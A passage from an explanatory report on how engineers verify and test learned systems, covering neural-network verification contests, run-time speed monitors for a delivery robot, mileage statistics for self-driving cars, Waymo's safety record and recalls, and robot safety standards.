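Kaulen also supplied six image classifiers that he had trained to be easier to verify. One labelled 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and that no change of up to two shades per colour value would alter it. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight shades, labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool produced proofs for 35.5 per cent. The tool ran out of time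 on only 1.3 per cent of that network's cases, so most of the missing proofs reflect real failures by the network. A buyer would have to decide whether resistance to changes that may never occur is worth so many extra mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### When the proof is wrong

Verification tools can have bugs themselves. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. Agate produced 955 of them, which its developer blames on a late bug. The winner had one, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers had produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. One of them, Stanley Bak, was also an organiser of the competition.

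The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. On 200 cases involving image networks, a tool called ACT claimed a proof for every one, while no other tool claimed more than 123. ACT had made ten errors elsewhere, though these claims could still be right. False claims would probably have gone unnoticed, because the people who supplied the cases had excluded nearly every picture with a known counterexample. For this reason, some other problem sets contain hidden counterexamples or have known answers. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that separate software can check.

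Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that in the previous year's contest, some inputs broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. A company would therefore need to know that its proof applies to the chip in the robot.

A proof also applies only to the network the engineers checked. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, warn that any change to a system may invalidate its proofs. If engineers retrained a pedestrian detector on pictures of snow, they would have to verify it again, but they would know exactly which proofs to redo, and software could do most of the checking.

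### What engineers can write down

Most of the picture properties in the competition have the same form. Given a picture x and a small distance ε, the network must give the same label to every picture x′ whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε. Engineers cannot define "recognises every pedestrian" this exactly, because nobody has a mathematical description of every picture that contains a pedestrian.

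A proof about small changes also does not show that the original output was correct. If the detector misses a wheelchair user in the original photograph, a proof may show only that it will also miss her in every slightly altered version.

These proofs also cover tiny sets of inputs compared with what a robot will encounter. In the indoor object problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. A delivery robot at 4 miles an hour travels that far in about 6 microseconds. One metre of movement would take 50,000 such proofs, and they would apply to only one scene, one direction of travel and one kind of light.

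The competition entry most similar to a pedestrian detector was a scaled-down object detector that works on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. Entrants tried to prove that at least one of its boxes would still identify the same object after a small change to the picture. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This is useful evidence about the detector's stability near those 72 pictures, but engineers would still need ordinary tests to find out how often it is right.

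Proofs are much closer to what people want when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. The aircraft networks have five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of encounters. In another set of 12 problems, the task was to determine whether a controller with two to six inputs satisfied a safety property for every state within stated limits. Three tools settled all 12, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. But these results depend on a model of how the machine moves, and the proofs don't cover errors in that model.

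### A speed limit that the network cannot override

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by verifying a run-time monitor and a safe fallback instead of the network itself. The monitor is a simpler component that watches the system in operation and switches to the fallback when the system crosses a limit. Verifying both can rule out one kind of harm. Haugh and colleagues suggest monitors for behaviour that engineers cannot assure in other ways, and Ranjbar and colleagues call for run-time checks alongside assurance during design.

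Suppose a learned planner chooses the delivery robot's speed. Between the planner and the motors, engineers insert a short hand-written program that reads the distance d to the nearest object ahead. As in the earlier stopping-distance example, assume that the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, that a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second, and that it must stop with half a metre to spare. At speed v, it needs a distance of

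0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4 + 1.4(0.3 + v/2) = v²/4 + v + 0.92 metres.

The highest safe speed is therefore 2(√(d + 0.08) − 1) metres per second. This is about 2 miles an hour when the nearest object is 2 metres away, and the robot must stand still at 0.92 metres or less. If the planner outputs a higher speed, the monitor overrides it and brakes.

Trying to prove that this works would reveal a mistake. The formula assumes a constant speed during the 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, but the planner may still be speeding the robot up. If a robot travelling at 2 miles an hour accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during that time, it will stop about 9 centimetres from the walker instead of 50. A test at steady speed would not show this. Once the engineers add the acceleration to the formula, they can prove that the robot will keep the half-metre gap until it stops, whatever speed the planner commands,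 as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The proof now depends heavily on its assumptions. The monitor can use a laser or ultrasound range sensor instead of a learned pedestrian detector, because it can slow down for both a toddler and a lamp post without telling them apart. But the sensor must still detect every object that matters and must not overestimate its distance. A laser beam may pass through a glass bus shelter or over a rope at ankle height, and the sensor cannot detect a child behind an advertising board. If its readings can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the engineers can subtract 10 centimetres from each one, but no such margin helps if the sensor misses the object entirely.

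The monitor needs a correct speed reading too. A sensor on a locked wheel may read zero while the robot slides across ice. The brakes must also slow the robot as quickly as assumed, even on wet leaves. And people must not approach faster than the formula allows. Someone 2 metres away who runs towards a robot at 3 metres a second would reach it before it stopped, even if it was travelling at only 2 miles an hour.

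Engineers can make the assumptions more cautious, but this makes the robot less useful. Even with the original figures, it would have to stand still whenever anything was within 0.92 metres ahead of it. On a crowded pavement, the operator would soon want an exception for people who are walking away or about to pass to one side. The monitor would then have to predict where people are going, which brings back some of the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

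Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that a monitor cannot by itself decide how to respond to a problem. If it detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, someone still has to decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. They consider it difficult to choose and verify the right fallback. If the delivery robot is halfway across a road, it may be safer to finish crossing than to stop, but the robot needs sensors that can detect an approaching car to make that choice.

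## Counting failures on the road and after an update

The proof about the delivery robot's speed limit holds only if the sensors, the brakes and the people on the pavement behave as the engineers assumed. Finding out how often they don't requires running the robot on real streets and counting the failures. Self-driving taxis have produced far more evidence of this kind than pavement robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service, and by mid-2026 its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver.

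### How many miles without a failure

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark.

Their reasoning is the same as for the delivery robot's 1,000 road crossings. If R is the chance that a car as deadly as human drivers gets through one mile without a fatal failure, and the miles are independent, its chance of a clean record over n miles is R^n. The confidence with which a clean record rules out a rate that high is

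C = 1 − R^n.

Rearranging gives R^n = 1 − C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3. With a failure rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives the required distance, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles.

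The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A good fleet may also fail the test by bad luck. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If a fleet has x deaths, chance alone gives that count a margin of error of about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20 per cent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², which is 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths, which would take the 100 cars 400 years. A safer fleet would need even longer, because it would have deaths less often.

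Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the driving should establish, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
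| The fleet is better than human drivers, if it is truly 20 per cent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes a test that would detect the improvement four times out of five. The rate for human drivers also changes during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better car design.

In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had considered what a company could show before mass operation was allowed, and that 100,000 cars on public roads already are mass operation.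 He compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Regulators can see from the statistics that most large airliners have been safe, but they have to decide in advance whether a new type will be safe.

### Combining miles with earlier evidence

Aviation faces this problem with much lower failure rates. Showing that an aircraft has fewer than one accident per billion flying hours would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the reliability of life-critical software.

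Littlewood and Strigini published a related argument in the same year. They asked how much a period of safe operation should raise someone's confidence in a system. Strigini recalls that the answer was almost nothing for the flying an airliner does before certification. Suppose a prototype flies 5,000 hours without an accident. An aircraft with one accident per billion hours would do this 99.9995 per cent of the time, but an aircraft 100 times as dangerous would do it 99.95 per cent of the time. The two are almost impossible to tell apart from the flights, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this other evidence could support such strong claims either.

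Strigini and his colleagues later applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's formula uses only a car's mileage, but no company would put a car on the road without analysing its hazards and testing it first. Bayesian inference can combine this earlier evidence with the miles driven. An assessor states how probable each failure rate seemed before the driving (the prior), then updates those probabilities using the driving results.

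Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, though. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a small part of the prior and assumes the least favourable version of the rest. For example, she may have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, which is lower than the rate p that the regulator would accept. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above p, since a rate just above p is the hardest unacceptable rate to rule out. After n miles without a failure, her confidence that the car meets the regulator's limit is at least

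θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent after 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the simple formula. If she starts with 50 per cent, she needs 300 million, and with 10 per cent she needs 524 million. The method can save most of the driving for a confident assessor, but a sceptical one needs more miles than the simple formula requires.

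The earlier evidence also has to show a margin of safety. If the assessor can say only that she is 90 per cent sure the car meets the limit p, the least favourable case puts the car exactly at that limit. Her confidence can then never rise above 90 per cent, however far the car drives without a failure. Someone still has to justify the starting figure from hazard analysis, track tests and simulated driving, all of which have weaknesses. Strigini acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

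Both calculations assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini agrees with Phil Koopman, another contributor to the exchange, that this assumption is usually wrong. He still thinks the calculations are useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. There is now enough driving to compare injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 47 crashes. Waymo has since extended the comparison to June and reported a 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes.

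These rounded figures imply approximate crash counts. If 47 fewer crashes is a 94 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about 3. The same calculation for June gives about 58 expected crashes and again 3 observed.

| | To March 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Over 220 million | 271.3 million |
| Serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers | About 50 | About 58 |
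| Serious-injury crashes involving Waymo | About 3 | About 3 |
| Reduction, with exact 95 per cent interval | 94% (82–99%) | 95% (85–99%) |
| Deaths expected at the national rate of 2013 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Chance of no deaths at that rate | 9% | 5% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's small count but treat the human benchmark as exact. The evidence on serious injuries is still strong, because the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before the difference could be due to chance. The difference would also remain under a much stricter benchmark. Human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but even at the Phoenix rate they would have had about 27 such crashes over the miles Waymo drove.

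The evidence on injuries of any severity is more precise. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected. A count of 183 has a margin of error of about 15 per cent, which is smaller than the 20 per cent Kalra and Paddock used as an example. But most of this evidence comes from a service already carrying the public, so it wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to allow the first driverless rides.

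Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet just as safe as human drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

### Deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and the table shows why. Even if there had been no deaths up to March, that would have been weak evidence that its cars were safer than the national average, because at the national rate there would still be a 9 per cent chance of no deaths over the same distance.

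Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo by 28 August 2026 and attributed none to Waymo. Earlier that month, a pedestrian in Dallas died after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo, according to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

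If Waymo kept up its pace of 4 million miles a week, it had driven about 300 million miles by the end of August. The national rate implies about 3.3 deaths over that distance. An exact interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the national rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

The national rate is also a poor match because it counts people who died, while Metzger's figure counts collisions involving a Waymo. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so this difference can be large. Waymo illustrates it with police data for 2022, which show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. It would also be unfair to exclude the three collisions because another driver caused them, unless one also excluded blameless drivers' crashes from the human benchmark.

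### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's researchers developed the comparison and published the methods in peer-reviewed papers. Anyone can download the data and check the crashes against reports that companies must file with the federal government. But the mileage figures come from Waymo and are harder for outsiders to check.

The human benchmark covers all drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. A passenger may care more about how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver, but Waymo says there are no public data on taxi crashes and mileage to make this comparison. Waymo also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. The choice of benchmark made little difference in that study, as Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than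 drivers of recent car models.

The benchmark adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. It corrects for unreported human crashes in the figures for injuries of any severity but not in those for serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. Waymo could also look better than it should, because it marks a crash's severity as unknown when it can't obtain a police report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 per cent.

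The comparison also uses human crash rates for surface streets only, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways (motorways), and it leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police statistics on human drivers would also omit a car that nobody touched, so the rule applies equally to Waymos and human drivers, but stopping in the wrong place may be a more common mistake for a driverless car than for a person.

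Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been at fault in only one crash, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The review found that nearly all of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved excessive caution, and that the crashes were consistent with the company's safety claims. But it relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

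The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end ones. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said the consistency between cities strengthened the conclusions. The available criticism from outsiders mostly concerns particular failures, not the statistics. In FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, Neel Bhatt, a research scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said the cars will not work well in situations missing from their training data and suggested a slower roll-out.

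### Miles driven by older software

Waymo's totals combine every software release since the driverless service began. The company argues that splitting them by release would leave too few miles for each, and points out that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. The totals fairly measure what the service has done so far, but future passengers will ride with the latest release, which may have driven hardly any of those miles.

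Suppose the whole fleet switches to a new release and drives 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 14 million miles without one to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the new release has a lower rate. That would take three and a half weeks. Earlier releases had about 3 such crashes in 271 million miles, so establishing that the new one is no worse would take about 271 million miles without a serious-injury crash. That is well over a year of driving, and the company will almost certainly have replaced the release by then.

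Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the new release, because the update leaves the brakes, the sensors and much of the software as they were. An assessor can treat those miles as evidence about the old release and ask separately whether the update made things worse. If she has 95 per cent confidence that the old release met the limit and 90 per cent confidence that the update did no harm, she can have at least 85 per cent confidence in the new one. The bound comes from adding the two possible errors, 5 and 10 per cent, and it holds even if they are related. However many old miles there are, her guaranteed confidence in the new release can't rise above 90 per cent until it has driven enough itself. The old miles can't show whether the update did harm, so the 90 per cent figure has to come from tests before release, for which Waymo has its own criteria.

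### The school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to know whether an update has worked. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week.

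Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, calling the Atlanta incident an "edge case". But the Austin school district documented 19 similar violations that autumn. In one, a Waymo passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

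The cause was partly a conflict between two requirements. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would correctly stop for a bus, but the software could then classify the car as being in the way and drive on. Each requirement is sensible by itself, and a team could test both separately without finding the fault, which appears only when the car must both wait for a vehicle and avoid blocking it.

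The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which was not included. The first of Atlanta's six cases happened in May, so either the fault was older than the August release or that case had another cause.

Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Three days after the update, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. By 1 December the district had recorded a twentieth violation, which it said happened after the update (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

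BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives a higher count, at least five violations after Waymo told the district it had fixed the problem. These are among the 19 on the district's November list, so some probably happened while Waymo was still rolling out the corrected software. The number of failures after the fix depends on which date one uses for it.

In December Waymo filed a recall of just over 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a formal record of the update already installed, so Waymo did not take the vehicles off the road.

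Another violation followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency. The assistant made the error this time, so a software update that corrected only the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented it. Validating the car also requires testing the assistants, the wording of the questions they receive, and what they can see.

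In November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a remedy worked, and opening one does not mean the agency has found that it failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

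Waymo and the regulator could both be right. The November 2025 fix may have been inadequate, and later changes may have solved the problem by the spring. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a citation requires someone to record the car and report it. Schools also close for the summer, so the cars met fewer school buses between March and November than they would have if schools had stayed open.

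### Three thousand clean encounters

Kalra and Paddock's formula also works for buses, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, R is 0.999 and

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.

The company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A single failure would raise this to about 4,700. The school districts' reports count violations but not the buses that Waymo's cars stopped for correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

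If the cars in one city met 50 stopped buses each school day, 3,000 encounters would take 60 school days, or about three months. Waymo made at least three software changes in the three months from 20 August to 17 November 2025. If each new release restarted the count, the company might never reach 3,000.

A limit of one in 1,000 isn't very strict either. A national fleet that met 500 stopped buses a day could pass one illegally every two days and still be close to the limit. Yet even showing that a fleet meets it would take thousands of encounters, including buses at night, on wide roads and behind other traffic, and cases where the car requests help from a remote assistant.

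Checking the claim that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers around school buses also requires a human failure rate. That rate may be high, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident. But to calculate it, districts would have to count the drivers who stop as well as those who don't. Even a known human rate would not settle what the regulator should accept, because passing a stopped school bus is illegal however many other people do it.

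### Floods and closed lanes

Two other faults led to recalls in 2026. In May Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because some of its cars were entering flooded streets, and it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the software fault that caused this. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the recall and an analysis of federal data in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

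The other fault was on freeways, where the software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, after making changes. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the June recall report described more than a dozen cases of vehicles entering closed work zones. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into another construction zone, on US 101. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway.

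California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

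These faults are compatible with a 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes. A car that passes a bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, and the human crash rates used for comparison exclude freeways. Even a fault that did cause injuries could be hard to see in the average. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers happened near stopped school buses, and that Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 0.6 crashes to Waymo's three, and the overall reduction would still be about 94 per cent.

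Cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three Waymos on US 101 seem to have done, whereas when one human driver misreads a construction sign, the next may read it correctly. A fleet's errors are therefore not independent, although the failure-free formula assumes they are. Ten thousand trips past a well-marked closure may reveal little about how the fleet will handle a badly marked one, where every car could fail.

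Before it lifts its freeway ban, the California DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo has to show what its current software does at closed lanes, including ones that differ from those where it failed, because more injury-free miles on city streets cannot provide this evidence.

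## Testing robots that work among people

Few robot makers have anything like Waymo's 271 million miles. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically run between 10 and 60 trials when they test a robot arm on a task such as folding a towel. After each attempt, somebody has to unfold the towel and put it back. Trials also wear out grippers and motors, so the robot changes slightly over hundreds of trials.

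Nobody can reset the scene exactly between trials either. The towel lands in different folds each time, and the light changes during the day. If a team tests one program in the morning and another in the afternoon, the change in light may explain part of the difference in their results.

Failures can also damage things or injure people. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests ended early because of safety concerns for one program on a drawer task, after a single trial, and for another on a microwave task, after nine. Stopping was sensible, but it means nobody knows how often the dangerous behaviour would have occurred.

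Robotics Through Science Fiction lists three ways a robot can fail: an outside force, a fault in its hardware or software, and a failure in how people and the robot interact. The last is hard to test because people change their behaviour around the robot. A technician running a trial knows where the arm will swing and stands clear, but a warehouse worker who has seen the robot stop for her a hundred times may begin to cut across its path. A week of trials with newcomers would not reveal this.

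### Safety without testing the program

Factories have used robot arms for decades without having to show that the arms were intelligent. Engineers put a fence around the arm and fit its gate with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. As with a run-time monitor, the person's safety then doesn't depend on what the program would have done next. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists other options, including scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions.

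The main standard for these robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a participant in ISO's robotics committee, describes the main changes. An installation must have an emergency stop and a protective stop, which ends dangerous movement when a device such as a light curtain detects someone. It must also be able to limit the robot's speed to 250 millimetres a second or less. At 250 millimetres a second, the arm moves 7.5 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds a person might take to react.

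Each safety function has a default performance level, but designers can use a different one if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. The default for the protective stop corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can support such a figure because a stop circuit has few parts, with known failure rates.

Some robot arms work beside people without a fence. ISO 10218 limits the force and pressure of their contact with people, and distinguishes between trapping a person's hand against a table and pushing their arm aside. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the revision also specifies how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, which are weak enough to qualify for lighter requirements.

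A tester can check all of this with a stopwatch, a force gauge and a circuit diagram. These tests measure how fast the arm moves, how hard it presses and how reliably it stops, but not whether it picks up the right object. IBF Solutions' summary does not mention learned behaviour. The omission is reasonable for an arm behind a fence, where a wrong decision ruins a workpiece but hurts nobody.

### Robots that fall when they stop

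A robot that walks around a building has no fence to keep people away from it. Limits on force and pressure also protect people less when the robot can do many different jobs. An engineer can measure the pressure from a particular gripper holding a particular part, but a general-purpose robot may hold a sponge one minute and a kitchen knife the next, depending on its learned program.

Cutting the power is the simplest safeguard for a robot, but one that balances would fall. Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres when it falls. The fall releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules, more than seven times the kinetic energy of a 55-pound delivery robot at 5 miles an hour. If the humanoid is 1.6 metres tall, it could land on anyone within about that distance.

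The robot's designers could have it crouch or sit down before the power goes off. But then the motors, balance sensors and balancing software all have to keep working during an emergency, so they become part of the safety function. If the balancing software is a learned component, engineers have to show that it works when something else has already gone wrong.

Existing standards did not fully cover industrial robots that have to balance. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it as a working draft in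 June 2025, and a year later it was a committee draft open for consultation, so its requirements could still change.

According to ISO's summary, the draft sets requirements for all significant hazards, including those from misuse a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The summary lists no specific tests, such as tests of how far a robot may fall or how it must stop, and does not mention learned behaviour. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is still to come.

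The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 10218-1 also excludes uses with public access (ISO, 2025). Neither document would therefore cover a humanoid that stacks shelves while a supermarket is open, or a pavement delivery robot. ISO refers makers of robots for non-industrial places to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

### A fair trial of two policies

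Safety standards largely don't cover a robot's learned program, so developers and buyers have to test it themselves. Roboticists call this program a policy when it turns camera images and other readings into motor commands. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) examined whether policies trained on many tasks did better than policies trained on one. Its 1,800 trials on real robots are a good example of how to compare policies.

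The researchers tried to choose tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because two policies that nearly always succeed, or nearly always fail, are hard to tell apart. They varied the objects' starting positions. For each arrangement, they ran every policy once, in random order, before moving to the next, so if the light faded during the day, it affected all the policies about equally.

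Between runs, the operator moved the objects back until a live camera picture matched an overlaid image of the intended scene. The operator didn't know which policy was running, so could not favour one when deciding whether an apple slice counted as cut. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of them.

The researchers ran each policy 50 times on each real task, which is more than many teams manage. If a team runs only 20 trials and its robot succeeds in 18, the measured success rate is 90 per cent, but an exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The robot's true failure rate might be anywhere from about one in 80 attempts to nearly one in three.

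Suppose a second policy succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, failing five times where the first failed twice. With 20 trials each, chance alone would divide seven failures at least this unevenly about 41 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.4), so the result does not show that the policies differ. The second policy would have had to succeed 11 or fewer times for this test to find a difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

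The first policy may still be better. If the true rates are 90 and 75 per cent, the team needs about 100 trials of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes a trial, including the reset, testing one task takes nearly 17 hours.

Even with 50 trials of each policy, the Toyota team could tell the policies' success rates apart on only two of its five hardest real-world tasks. It could tell the policies apart on four when it gave partial credit for completing steps such as grasping an apple.

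### Stopping early

A team with an unclear result may be tempted to run a few more trials and test again, but each extra test adds to the risk of a false discovery. If two policies are equally good and a team tests for a difference at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points during the trials, it has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. After each pair of trials, she multiplies it by

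1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, from 0 for no progress to 1 for success, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that she sets before the trials. She declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, the score does not grow on average, and such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore check it after every pair of trials and keep her risk of a false discovery below 5 per cent.

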